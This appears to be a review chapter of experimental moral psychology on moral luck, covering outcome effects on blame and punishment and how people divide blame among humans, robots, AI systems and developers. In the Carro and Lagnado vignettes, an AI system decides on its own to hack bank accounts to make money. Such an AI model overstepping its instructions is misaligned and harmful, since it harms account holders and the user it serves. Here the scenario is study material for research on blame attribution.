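Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives two people who took the same risk the same score, whatever happened next. Since the 1960s, psychologists have tested whether ordinary people also judge such pairs equally. They mostly use vignette experiments, in which people judge short invented stories that differ in one or a few details. To study luck in results, researchers write one story with two endings and ask how wrong the act was, or how much blame or punishment the person deserves. If the average answers for the two endings differ by more than chance would explain, researchers call the difference an outcome effect.

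Researchers can show a story's lucky and unlucky endings to different people or to the same people, and the choice affects the results. *Moral luck in investment contexts* (Max and Uhl, 2023) describes an example from Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel, in which a scientist manipulates data to get a drug approved. People who read that the drug had lethal side effects judged the scientist more harshly than people who read that it was safe. But people who read both versions didn't think the side effects should make a moral difference.

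Real accidents are more like the design in which each person sees one ending. A newspaper reader hears about the patient in hospital and not about the equally careless firm whose users were fine. Seeing both endings lets people consider whether the difference should matter. But it also makes the researchers' interest fairly obvious, and some people may give matching answers just to look consistent.

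### Wrongness, blame and punishment in a welding class

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two drunk drivers who skid on a snowy road in Massachusetts. Hal hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine. Peter hits and kills a young girl and faces two and a half to 15 years in prison. Cushman suspected that people would call the two men's behaviour equally wrong but still want Peter punished more, so he put each question to a separate group of 160 people.

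In one of the stories, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. Cushman made eight versions by independently varying whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed that welding would burn it, and whether it got burned. Each person read one version of each of eight stories, so nobody saw the same story with two endings.

| Question | Variation explained by belief | By desire | By result |
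|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should she be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief mattered most for every question, which makes sense because serving a guest a cake you think is poisoned is wrong even if you don't want to hurt anyone. The result hardly affected judgments of wrongness but substantially affected blame and punishment. The percentages describe the average rating of each version of a story. Averaging removes much of the disagreement between individuals, so the result would explain less of the variation in single answers.

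In a further experiment, Jenny's partner always got burned, either by Jenny or by picking up another piece of hot metal. People gave less blame for a failed attempt to hurt someone if the victim got hurt in some other way than if nobody got hurt. Cushman thinks this is because we judge in two ways at once. We start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and we start from an act and ask what the person believed and wanted. When the other piece of metal causes the burn, we see that Jenny didn't cause it, so we blame her less. When nobody gets burned, there is no cause to look for, so we judge her only by what she was trying to do.

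Suppose the health assistant recommends a dangerous dose because the firm was careless, but a pharmacist's unrelated error injures the patient first. If Cushman is right, people might blame the firm less than if the patient had not been injured, although the firm was just as careless.

### Both endings at once

In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery used one story in several experimental designs. Anna tells her two-year-old son to wait beside the bath while she answers the phone. She comes back five minutes later and finds him drowned. Beth does the same, but when she comes back her son is still standing where she left him.

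When 196 people each read about one of the mothers, they judged Anna more harshly. Psychologists usually express such a gap as an effect size, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The effect size was 0.44 for wrongness, 0.39 for blame and 0.79 for punishment.

Another 95 people read about both mothers, and all three gaps shrank. Of these people, 89% rated the two mothers' behaviour equally wrong and 87% rated them equally blameworthy, but only 64% gave them equal punishment.

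Some of that agreement could come from the seven-point scale. People in a later experiment rated Anna's behaviour 6 out of 7 for wrongness on average, so anyone who gave Beth a 7 could not rate Anna higher. But Kneer and Machery also asked 89 people directly whether Anna was as blameworthy as Beth, and 87% agreed, though only 60% agreed completely. Just 52% agreed that the two deserved the same punishment.

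Their other story closely resembles the case of the two firms. John, a toymaker, buys paint from a supplier that has had problems with lead. He believes the supplier has fixed them and doesn't test the paint. It contains lead, and three children die. Frank does the same, but his paint turns out to be fine. Among 254 people who each read about only one toymaker, the effect of the outcome was 0.36 for wrongness, 0.33 for blame and 1.07 for punishment. Of 320 people who read about both, 83% gave them equal blame but only 55% gave them equal punishment. If people think about AI firms in the same way, most would blame the two firms equally after hearing about both, but they would be divided over whether to punish the unlucky one more.

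Skoczeń (2023), in *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, used similar designs to study abandoned crimes. In many countries, someone who starts a crime and then tries to undo it gets a lighter sentence only if they succeed in undoing it. In Skoczeń's story, a botanist injects acid into the soil around a neighbour's tree because it blocks her view. A few days later she has second thoughts and injects an antidote, which either saves the tree or fails. Each of 217 people read one ending, and another 73 people read both.

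| Story and question | Effect size, one ending | Effect size, both endings | Rated both people the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bath: wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Bath: blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Bath: punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |
| Tree: wrongness | 0.08 | 0.14 | 81% |
| Tree: blame | 0.62 | 0.20 | 83% |
| Tree: punishment | 0.79 | 0.31 | 64% |

Comparing the endings cut the effects on blame and punishment in the tree story by more than half. The effect on punishment remained statistically significant. The effect on blame missed the usual threshold very narrowly, in a group about a third as large, so the result doesn't show that it disappeared. Skoczeń also asked 103 people directly whether the lucky and unlucky botanists deserved the same punishment, and 82% said they did, compared with 52% for Anna and Beth. More people may have agreed about the botanists because only a tree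 died, or because both botanists had tried to put things right.

Judgments of blame followed the same pattern as judgments of punishment in Cushman's experiments, but the same pattern as judgments of wrongness in Kneer and Machery's. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, suggest that the wording of the questions could explain the difference. Cushman asked how much blame Jenny deserved, which people may have understood as blame for the burn. Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy Anna was for leaving her son alone, which Beth had also done. This closely resembles Zimmerman's distinction between being to blame for more things and being more to blame. If researchers ask who is "more to blame" for an accident, the answers may not show which of these meanings people had in mind.

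### Why the unlucky person seems more careless

Cushman's stories stated what Jenny believed, but in everyday life we usually have to guess. Guglielmo (2015) points out in *Moral judgment as information processing* that a bad result can influence the guess. In *Mental states*, a review of more recent research, Kupfer (2026) calls this reasoning from the outcome to the mind "backwards inference".

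Kneer and Machery gave each of 566 people one version of the bath story and asked what the mother, Anna, knew, what she believed, what she should have believed and how likely an accident had been. The drowning made no clear difference to what people thought she knew or believed. But people who read that the boy drowned put the chance of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% among those who read that he didn't. They were also more inclined to say that Anna should have realised an accident was likely. So Levy seems partly right that harm makes us think worse of a person's state of mind, though here it affected what people thought Anna should have realised rather than what they thought she believed.

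The answers are consistent with an explanation in which people who learn of the harm think the risk was larger, so they see the person who took it as more negligent and judge that person more harshly. In the toymaker story, this could explain the harm's effect on judgments of wrongness and blame, but it left much of the effect on punishment unexplained.

Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (2023), found the same chain in ten experiments with 2,043 people. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards. They also tested whether hindsight bias caused the change in perceived risk, as earlier researchers had often assumed. According to Nobes and colleagues, the effects on perceived risk, negligence and blame became much smaller when people saw both endings, thought about the other ending first or received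 an expert's estimate of the risk, but the effect on punishment shrank less.

Imagining a different outcome can also make people more lenient. The Nautilus article *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments* (2017) describes an experiment by the psychologist Heather Lench and colleagues about a man who throws a brick off a bridge onto a freeway without seeing where it will land. People recommended a milder punishment after imagining how the brick might have hurt nobody.

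Nobes and colleagues varied carelessness as well as the result. In their story, Peter Garmess comes home early, hears noises upstairs and knows that his family is away. He fetches a baseball bat or a gun and kills the man he finds in his daughter's bedroom. The man is either a burglar or his daughter's boyfriend, who had come to collect some of her things. The researchers asked 300 people, most of them British, to rate Garmess on scales from 0 to 10. Average ratings were 2.0 points higher for punishment, 1.8 for wrongness and 1.1 for blame when the victim was the boyfriend rather than a burglar.

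People also considered Garmess more negligent if he had killed the boyfriend. Once the researchers took this into account, the victim's identity made no clear difference to judgments of punishment or wrongness, and people blamed Garmess slightly less if he had killed the boyfriend.

A second experiment, with 241 people, sharpened both contrasts. The burglar now ran off unharmed. In a new version, Garmess had no weapon and only called out, which startled the intruder, who fell down the stairs. If the intruder was the boyfriend, he hit his head and died. When Garmess was unarmed, people rated him low on everything, and the death made no clear difference. When he was armed, the death made a large difference, especially to punishment. Most people wanted a severe punishment only if they thought Garmess had been negligent and somebody had died.

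This is close to the view that results can increase blame only for someone who was already at fault. It is encouraging for a careful AI developer whose system hurts someone anyway, provided people accept that the developer was careful. But an earlier study by Mazzocco and colleagues also included an unarmed Garmess, and people blamed him slightly more if he had caused an innocent man's death. Nobes and colleagues report that when people aren't told whether someone took care before an accident, they tend to assume that the person didn't.

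In all these studies, ratings of negligence and blame rise together, so it is hard to tell which influences the other. The psychologist Mark Alicke argues that people first want to blame whoever did the harm and then call them careless to justify the blame. Nobes and colleagues reply that swapping the gun for a bat, or for no weapon, changed people's judgments even when the result was the same. This is good evidence that carelessness affects blame, but, as the researchers accept, angry people could still exaggerate how careless someone was.

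The unlucky people in these stories have also often made a mistake. Anna wrongly believed her son would stay where he was. In an experiment by Liane Young and colleagues, also described in Nautilus, a father called Mitch leaves his son beside a bath. People blamed Mitch more if his son got in, even if the boy came to no harm and usually did as he was told. So some of the blame that seems to be for causing harm may be for having been wrong.

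Most of these volunteers were American or British, and people elsewhere may judge differently. Nobes and colleagues discuss a study by McNamara and colleagues in Fiji, where people on the Yasawa Islands judged accidental harms more severely than failed attempts to do harm. In one story, a man at a crowded party trips and hits a seated guest in the eye. McNamara and colleagues concluded that Yasawans give more weight to results than to intentions. But Yasawans may expect people to look where they are going, and the researchers didn't ask participants how careless the man was.

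### Investors who lose money

Max and Uhl asked people to judge a business decision. Amanda Roberts, a bank's head of financial planning, takes advice and buys complicated products whose value depends on the price of oil. Some years later, the bank makes either a large profit or a heavy loss. In other versions, she works for a car company or a local authority. On a scale from 0 (very moral) to 100 (very immoral), 367 people rated her 31 on average after a profit and 37 after a loss. After a loss, they were also less likely to call the decision "investing" and more likely to call it "speculating" or "gambling".

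In a second experiment, 368 people rated the decision before they knew how it turned out. They then learned the result and could keep or change their rating. Those who heard about a profit moved their rating by less than one point on average, while those who heard about a loss moved theirs more than five points toward immoral. Max and Uhl conclude that the outcome effect is conscious, because people could see their first answer and deliberately changed it.

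An invitation to reconsider might itself encourage people to change their answers, but both groups received the same invitation, and the average changed much only among people who learned of a loss. In both experiments, answers after a profit and answers after a loss differed by about a quarter of the typical spread, so committing to an answer beforehand doesn't seem to have reduced the effect of the outcome much.

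The experiment doesn't show that people think a loss by itself makes a decision worse. Participants knew they were changing their answers, but they may have done so because they now thought the investment had been riskier than it looked. None of them compared Roberts with an equally careful investor who made money, so we don't know whether they would have defended judging the two differently if they had seen both.

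### Bias, evidence or a view about punishment

These results can be understood in at least three ways. One is that the outcome effect is a bias, meaning that people are making a mistake by their own standards. The main evidence for this is that most people reject a difference in blame once they see both cases. Hindsight bias could explain the mistake, since someone who has just read about a drowned child finds it hard to imagine how the afternoon looked before the drowning.

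Nobes and colleagues interpret the effect as largely reasonable. The stories give few details about precautions, so a bad result can be evidence about how dangerous the situation was. Suppose half of all toddlers have a 10% chance of drowning when left beside a full bath and the other half have a 1% chance. If a child drowns, the chance that he was one of the high-risk children rises from 50% to 91%. If he doesn't, it falls only to 48%. So it isn't necessarily irrational to think the risk was higher in Anna's case than in Beth's.

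But higher risk doesn't automatically mean greater negligence. Kneer and Machery point out that negligence in both law and ethics normally depends on how likely the harm was at the time of the action. If neither mother could tell which kind of child she had, Anna was no more careless than Beth.

Nobes and colleagues have a better argument in the case of Garmess. Readers who learn that the intruder was a burglar may never consider that he could have been someone innocent. Those who learn that he was the boyfriend realise that Garmess should have considered this. If so, learning the result reminds them of a risk a careful person would have considered, and the mistake is made by the first group, who judge the lucky Garmess too leniently.

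Comparing the two designs can't settle whether hindsight bias or reasonable inference better explains the difference in blame. If the cause is hindsight bias, the difference should shrink when people see both endings together, because the second ending reminds them of what else might have happened. If the cause is reasonable inference, it should also shrink, because nothing suggests that one person took less care than the other. Both seem to be involved, and both make a good record of what was known beforehand more useful.

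Inferring carelessness from a bad outcome doesn't fully explain why people punish it more. In an experiment that Guglielmo describes, a person rolled a die that could produce a good, neutral or bad outcome, and others punished the roller more if a bad outcome came up by chance. Everyone knows the odds of a die, so a bad roll isn't evidence that the roller was careless. Martin and Cushman (2016) suggest that punishment depends on results because its function is to teach people to behave differently. That could explain why people have the impulse to punish according to results even if, as Nobes and colleagues note, they are usually thinking about what the offender deserves.

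Some people seem committed to punishing bad results more, even when they see both cases. This isn't the majority view in most of these experiments, since 64% gave Anna and Beth the same punishment and 55% did so for the toymakers. People also know that courts punish drivers more harshly if they kill someone, and some may be repeating what they take to be normal.

### From survey answers to what people deserve

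Philosophers on both sides make claims about how people react to lucky and unlucky agents, and surveys can test those claims. Kneer and Machery conclude that the puzzle of luck in results doesn't arise, because most people don't share the intuition that Anna is more blameworthy than Beth. This conclusion is too strong, because people do treat unlucky agents worse when they see a single case, and they nearly always see cases one at a time. A philosopher who still finds Anna more blameworthy after comparing the two also still faces the puzzle, however many people disagree.

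The experiments do more to weaken Moore's argument, which treats our harsher reactions to people who cause harm as evidence that they deserve more blame. If people react more harshly mostly because they think the unlucky person took a bigger risk, their reactions are poor evidence about two people who took the same risk. Moore could reply that reading two versions of a drowning side by side makes the death feel like a detail in a puzzle, and that people see its importance better when they read about it alone. But he would then have to explain why the same people usually judge the lucky and unlucky person alike when they think carefully.

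These answers weaken an argument for result luck, but they don't prove the control principle. The 87% who rated Anna and Beth equally blameworthy could be wrong, and a larger sample would only give a more exact estimate of how many people agree with them. A conclusion about what anyone deserves requires a further premise, such as that people judge more reliably when they have compared both cases. That premise is plausible, because comparison corrects for the way a risk looks larger in hindsight, but it is a claim about good moral reasoning that a survey can't establish. The answers count for more if responsibility depends on our practices of blaming, but we would still have to decide whether to follow the judgments people make about a single case or those they make when comparing two.

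Nobes and colleagues recommend deciding how negligent, blameworthy and wrong someone was before choosing a punishment. An investigator could go further and judge the skipped dosing test before learning whether anyone was hurt. But Max and Uhl's volunteers first rated the investor without knowing the result and still gave lower ratings after a loss, so the investigator's first verdict would probably have to be binding.

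## Experiments on how people judge machines and the people behind them

In the experiments described so far, the lucky or unlucky agent was always a person. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested the same kind of luck with a robot. In their story, a robot named Jarvis manages potato fields for a farming company and spreads a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Many people nearby suffer serious health problems if the season is dry, because nothing dilutes the fertilizer, but none do if it is rainy.

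Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot with artificial intelligence that makes its own decisions. Jarvis also either knows or doesn't know about the pollution. Each of 513 people in the US read one of the 12 versions and rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved.

| Factor | Variation explained in wrongness | Variation explained in blame |
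|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 18.9% | 21.9% |
| Whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Whether anyone was hurt | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Whether the effect of harm depended on who Jarvis was | 2.5% | 4.0% |

Each percentage leaves out the variation that the other factors explain. Knowledge mattered far more than any other factor. Harm had a small effect on judgments of wrongness and no detectable effect on blame.

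The overall figure for blame combines effects that partly cancel out. People blamed the employee and the company more when somebody was hurt, provided Jarvis hadn't known about the pollution. But they blamed the robot less when somebody was hurt, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect.

### How strong the inverse outcome effect is

Researchers usually measure the strength of such evidence with a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if chance alone were responsible. By convention, they want it below 0.05. It was 0.047 for the robot that knew about the pollution and 0.078 for the robot that didn't know. Each version had only about 43 participants, so a few different answers could have moved either p-value across that threshold.

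Both differences are in the same direction, and combining them gives a p-value of about 0.008. But Stuart and Kneer hadn't predicted the effect and noticed it only when they looked at the results, so that figure probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The evidence that harm affects blame differently for robots than for people and companies is much stronger (p < 0.001). But that difference would also exist if harm had no effect on how much people blame a robot.

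People's views of what the robot knew shifted in the same direction. When the story said that the robot knew about the pollution and somebody was hurt, people agreed less strongly that the robot had known than that the human employee had. A bad result usually makes people think worse of a human's state of mind, but it seems to have had the opposite effect with the robot. Stuart and Kneer suspect that this is why people blamed the robot less.

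Stuart and Kneer offer three explanations. The one they favour is that when people get hurt, readers look for a human who is really responsible, because they don't want a harm that nobody answers for. When nobody gets hurt, readers don't need to find a human and are willing to blame the robot. The second explanation is that people use blame to teach. If the robot happens to cause no harm, they want to correct the robot, but if people get hurt, they want to correct whoever deployed it. The third is that people blame wrongdoers partly to warn others, and switching off one robot doesn't deter other robots. Stuart and Kneer point out that this third explanation doesn't account for how much people blame the robot when nobody gets hurt.

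If either of the first two explanations is right, blame moves to somebody else, so people should blame the farming company more in the dry season than in the rainy one. The experiment can't show whether they do, because people rated only Jarvis. A follow-up could test this by adding a question about the company.

If people judge health assistants the way they judged the robot, they will blame an assistant that put someone in hospital less than an equally flawed one that hurt nobody. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can't deserve blame at all, and on that view the mistake is to blame the assistant that hurt nobody so much. Stuart and Kneer worry that a machine that learned from people's blame might learn to choose riskier situations, because it would get milder criticism after hurting someone than after avoiding harm by luck.

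Two other experiments test nearly the same thing, but their results differ. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, told 746 people about a driver with an AI assistant that gives warnings. On a scale from −100 to 100, people rated the assistant's responsibility 86 points higher on average when the driver avoided a crash than when the driver crashed. Their ratings of the driver's responsibility hardly changed. This resembles the inverse outcome effect, but responsibility for a good result means credit. A warning can help prevent a crash and does nothing to cause one, so it makes sense to give the assistant more credit than blame.

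The other result points the opposite way. *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Hong, Wang and Lanz in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers, particularly when the consequences were more severe. The experiment compared worse accidents with milder ones, not accidents with lucky escapes. Still, the result makes it unlikely that people generally judge machines more leniently as the harm gets worse.

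### Judging machines by their outcomes

A better-known finding also seems to contradict the inverse outcome effect. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. This conclusion comes from more than 80 experiments with 5,904 people in the US. In each experiment, some participants read about a human doing something and others read about a machine doing the same thing. For most scenarios, both groups then rated how harmful, intentional and morally wrong the action was.

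The researchers put all three ratings on scales from 0 to 1 and used harm (H) and intention (I) to predict wrongness (W). Leaving out a constant and the differences between individual raters, the model is

W = b₁H + b₂I + b₃HI

The last term allows harm to matter more when the action seems intentional. In one version of the model, the numbers were as follows.

| | Machines | Humans |
|---|---|---|
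| Harm (b₁) | 0.345 | 0.182 |
| Intention (b₂) | −0.168 | −0.163 |
| Harm × intention (b₃) | 0.303 | 0.513 |

When an action seems completely unintentional (I = 0), going from harmless to extremely harmful raises its predicted wrongness by 0.345 if a machine did it and by 0.182 if a human did. For a fully intentional action, the increases are 0.648 and 0.695. Perceived harm therefore counts for almost twice as much with machines in accidents, and for slightly less in deliberate acts. Perceived intention counts for less with machines when an action is extremely harmful. Going from accidental to fully intentional then adds 0.135 for a machine and 0.350 for a human.

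Hidalgo and colleagues acknowledge that the slogan about intentions and outcomes is a simplification. Ratings of harm alone explained more than 40% of the variation in wrongness for both machines and humans, while ratings of intention alone explained 2% at most. People seem to care about harm whether a person or a machine causes it, and intention matters mainly by making harm look worse. Hidalgo goes further in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, saying that intent is irrelevant when people judge machines. The model doesn't support this, because its harm-times-intention term for machines is well above zero.

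### Perceived harm and actual results

In the slogan, "outcome" means how harmful people thought an action was, not what happened. In one scenario, an excavator working on a building site digs through a grave that neither the driver nor the machine detects. People rated the action as more harmful when the excavator drove itself, although the grave and the human remains were the same in both versions.

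Conversely, someone might call it harmful to release an untested health assistant, even if nobody ever asks it about heart drugs, because they are thinking about the risk. People who disapprove of something for other reasons may also rate it as both harmful and wrong. So we can't tell from a strong link between ratings of harm and wrongness whether people would judge the same action differently if it had turned out better by luck. Hidalgo and colleagues also say that their model makes a "heroic assumption" by treating harm and intention as separate inputs, even though both ratings change when a machine replaces the human.

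In one group of scenarios, though, Hidalgo and colleagues made the result depend only on luck, as Stuart and Kneer did with the rain. A tsunami is heading for a town of 10,000 people. The decision-maker, who is either a politician or an algorithm, can save half of them for certain or try to save everyone with a 50% chance of success. In one version, the attempt to save everyone fails and many people die. In another it succeeds, and in a third the decision-maker takes the safe option.

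People considered the politician's decision more moral than the algorithm's whether the gamble succeeded or failed. When it failed, they also considered the algorithm's decision more harmful. They rated the two about equally on morality only when half the town was saved for certain. Versions with a forest fire and a hurricane gave similar results.

People judged the algorithm less favorably than the politician even when it saved the whole town, so they weren't judging it purely by its results. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people expect a politician to try to save everyone and give credit for trying, but see an algorithm that tries and fails as defective. This explains the failed rescue better than the successful one. People may see such a gamble as courageous when a politician takes it, but as just a calculation when an algorithm does.

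After a failed rescue, people judged the algorithm more harshly than the politician, but after a dry season they blamed the robot less than the employee. These findings can both be true because one concerns whether a decision was morally right and the other how much blame someone deserves. The goals also differed, since the politician was trying to save lives and Jarvis was trying to grow more potatoes. Someone might also think an algorithm made a terrible decision but blame the officials who let it decide. Together, the experiments don't support any simple rule about how luck affects people's judgments of machines.

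The experiments do suggest a problem for careful developers. In some scenarios, a car crashes because a tree falls or a person jumps into the road. People attributed more intention to a self-driving car than to a human driver, even though neither was really to blame. Hidalgo and colleagues think that people see such a crash as bad luck if a human was driving and as an error if a machine was. If they are right, many people will assume that an AI system that hurts someone was badly made. The careful firm whose assistant gave a dangerous dose would then have to persuade them that it had tested properly.

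### Machines that seem more like people

Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022), in *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, tested whether this way of judging depends on how human a machine seems. They analysed answers from 625 people in the UK, who read about Alice, described as either a human or one of four machines. The descriptions of the machines varied in agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel). Everyone then judged Alice's behaviour in nine scenarios, including the excavator and the failed evacuation.

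The machine's agency made a difference, but its ability to feel had no consistent effect. Zhang and colleagues reduced their results to three formulas:

- Human: W = 0.204H + 0.372I + 0.226HI + 0.161
- Machine with high agency: W = 0.215H + 0.222I + 0.310HI + 0.198
- Machine with low agency: W = 0.380H + 0.222I + 0.198

For a serious accident with a harm rating of 0.8 and an intention rating of 0.1, the predicted wrongness is 0.38 for a human, 0.42 for a machine that can plan and 0.52 for one that can't. Across all combinations of harm and intention, the average gap between the formulas for humans and machines is 0.030 for machines with high agency and 0.068 for those with low agency. The formulas make the difference look tidier than it was, because Zhang and colleagues left out the terms that weren't reliably different from zero. The formulas also use perceived harm, so they don't show how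 people would respond to luck.

The finding matters because companies increasingly sell AI systems as agents that plan and act for themselves, which may lead people to judge these systems more as they judge a person and be more forgiving of their accidents. Zhang and colleagues warn that a marketing team could choose its descriptions with this in mind. Joo found that the more of a mind people saw in an AI, the more they blamed it and the less they held humans accountable. A company that calls its product an autonomous colleague could therefore benefit from both effects after an accident, even though it built and tested the product no differently.

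### The pilot and the general

In most other experiments on AI and blame, the harm always happens and the researchers vary who or what caused it. These experiments don't test whether luck affects blame, but they show whom or what people blame.

In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) adapted Sparrow's bomber example into an experiment with 307 people in the US, Japan and Germany. General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and its pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead. The pilot is either an experienced human called Woods or an AI system called EMEX2. People rated how morally responsible the pilot and the general were for the deaths.

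They considered the bombing about equally wrong in both versions, but divided the responsibility differently. The table shows the effect sizes.

| Country | How much less responsible the AI pilot was than the human pilot | How much more responsible the general was for sending the AI |
|---|---|---|
| US | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Japan | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Germany | 1.22 | 0.73 |

People partly moved responsibility from the pilot to the general when the pilot was an AI. In the US and Germany, they clearly held the general responsible for the AI's crime but not for the human pilot's. But they held the general less responsible for sending the AI than they held a human pilot for dropping the bomb. The average responsibility assigned to the general and the pilot together was about the same whether the pilot was a human or an AI.

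Kneer and Christen's participants mostly didn't balk at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible for a death, although Sparrow wrote that we typically do. Their average rating of EMEX2's moral responsibility was above the middle of the scale in the US and Germany, and around the middle in Japan. They had just answered a separate question about who caused the deaths, so they are less likely to have simply confused being responsible with being a cause.

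Kneer and Christen conclude that the danger of a retribution gap is real, because people hold someone responsible even where many philosophers think nobody is. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it measured judgments about responsibility, not punishment. Someone can think that a general must answer for an attack without wanting to see him in prison. The experiment also doesn't settle whether holding him responsible is a mistake. Participants may have thought that sending an AI into battle was reckless and blamed him for that, which would be an ordinary fault.

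The results show that people can fill a responsibility gap badly, either by blaming a general who took every reasonable precaution or by shifting part of a careless general's responsibility to a machine that can't bear it. Kneer and Christen are particularly worried that people with something to hide will encourage the second mistake.

### Blame for companies

People also blame a company more when its machine causes harm than when a human working for it does. Stojilović and colleagues asked 2,647 people about a crash at a busy intersection that injures someone. On average, people rated the taxi company's blame at 34.8 out of 100 when a human drove the taxi that caused the injury, and at 68.4 when the taxi drove itself. They also blamed the injured person slightly more when the other car was autonomous, at 26.3 compared with 20.9.

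People first read a deliberately vague description of the crash and blamed the self-driving car a little more than the human driver. They then read details such as whether the driver or the car could have foreseen the crash and had tried to prevent it, and after that they blamed the two about equally on average. Evidence of an effort to prevent the crash substantially reduced blame, so people do take care into account when told about it. But that evidence concerned the driver or the car, not how carefully anyone at the company had tested the software.

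It may be fair that the company's blame doubled, since a firm that replaces its drivers with software takes over decisions the drivers used to make and so is responsible for more. But whether it deserves more blame depends on whether it was careless, and we can't tell from these figures how people would judge a company that had tested its cars well.

Similarly, Hidalgo and colleagues found that when an advertisement caused outrage, people put more of the responsibility on the company that commissioned it if an AI system, rather than a human, had designed it. Managers often delegate work partly so that somebody else will take the blame if it goes wrong, and an AI system seems less useful for this than an employee.

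People sometimes judge machines and humans alike, however. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people, using driving, medical and military scenarios in which a human and a machine acted independently and both contributed to a harm. People put more blame on whichever one had broken a rule or standard, whether that was the human or the machine. In the third study, more blame for one went with less blame for the other.

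This is encouraging for anyone who wants to judge by process, because people paid attention to who had behaved badly. But it also suggests that people treat blame as something to divide up. If a careless engineer and a malfunctioning machine both contribute to an injury, people may blame the engineer less because they also blame the machine, even though the engineer was just as careless.

### Users, AI systems and developers

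Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied how people divide blame between a user, an AI system and its developer. In most of their stories, someone asks an AI to make money, and the AI does so by hacking bank accounts. They varied who chose the goal and who chose the method, and in some versions swapped the roles of the human and the AI. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100.

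| What happens | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 47 |
| Human tells AI to make money, and AI decides to hack accounts | 50 | 74 |
| AI decides by itself to seek money and hack accounts | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to make money by hacking accounts | 87 | 57 |
| AI tells human to make money, and human decides to hack accounts | 94 | 26 |

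The second and last rows describe the same two roles with the human and the AI swapped. In both roles, a human gets more blame than an AI, and about twice as much in the role of innocently asking for money rather than deciding to steal it. So people blame AI systems a lot, but less than they blame a human for doing the same thing.

The third row is harder to explain. The AI chooses both the goal and the method, so the user seems to have done little to deserve blame, yet people blame this user as much as one who asked for money. Perhaps they think that anyone who uses such a system should watch it.

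In another study, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who resembles the two firms with untested health assistants. In one version, the developer skips the security tests that could have revealed that the AI can attack banks. The user asks for money and leaves the AI unsupervised, and the AI decides to hack accounts. In the other version, the developer runs the tests, learns what the AI can do and releases it anyway to beat competitors. The user then tells the AI to hack accounts.

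Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the theft in both versions, even though the developer had acted long before anyone lost money. Mentioning the developer reduced the blame for the user, especially the user who had only asked for money, but had little effect on the blame for the AI. These results suggest that people still blame the developer when the AI makes the final decision, although Matthias and Sparrow think they shouldn't.

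People blamed the developer about equally for skipping the tests and for ignoring their results. This is surprising, since knowingly releasing a dangerous product seems worse than failing to check whether it is dangerous. But the two versions also had different users. In the version where the developer ignored the results, the user set out to steal, which may have drawn some blame away from the developer. A fairer comparison would keep the user the same.

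The bank accounts also got hacked in every version. To find out whether people blame an unlucky developer more than a lucky one, researchers would have to add versions in which the developer skips the same test but, by chance, nobody loses money. They could also add a developer who tests thoroughly but whose users' accounts get hacked anyway. That would give the four developers discussed earlier and show whether people blame the careful, unlucky one more than they should.

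In their last study, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that worked out the steps and a separate tool that carried them out. When the user had asked only for money, this description reduced the average blame for the user from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing. The language model still got 70 and the tool got 79. A company could therefore shift blame away from people just by describing its product in more detail, even if everything it said was true.

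### Nurses and manual modes

Many proposals for closing responsibility gaps put a person in charge of the machine. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) tests how this affects blame in two experiments with 780 people. In the scenario, an AI system called Astra decides how urgently hospital patients need treatment. It gives one patient too low a priority, and the patient dies. Depending on the version, a nurse must approve each of Astra's decisions, can step in when necessary, or has no role once the system is running. Participants rated the responsibility of Astra, the nurse, the IT staff who designed the system and the hospital board that commissioned it.

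Ratings for Astra were about the same in all three arrangements. Whether the nurse had to approve decisions or could only step in also made almost no difference to anyone's rating. Regulators and scholars put a lot of weight on this distinction, but the public doesn't seem to. Having the nurse involved at all, however, had a very large effect on how responsible people considered the nurse, and a medium to large effect on their ratings of the IT staff and the board.

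The second experiment added a condition that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven consider necessary for real human control. The condition is that the system responds to the considerations the relevant people would find decisive, and that at least one person understands what it can and can't do. When the system failed to meet this condition, the ratings for the IT staff and the board changed, but the nurse's didn't.

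When a machine makes a mistake in a hospital, people seem to care more that a nurse was there than whether the nurse could have done anything useful. This looks like a way to misplace blame, because a nurse who is given a badly designed system has less control over its mistakes and should deserve less blame for them. A hospital that wanted to protect its board could put a nurse beside the machine, though people would still hold a bad design against the board.

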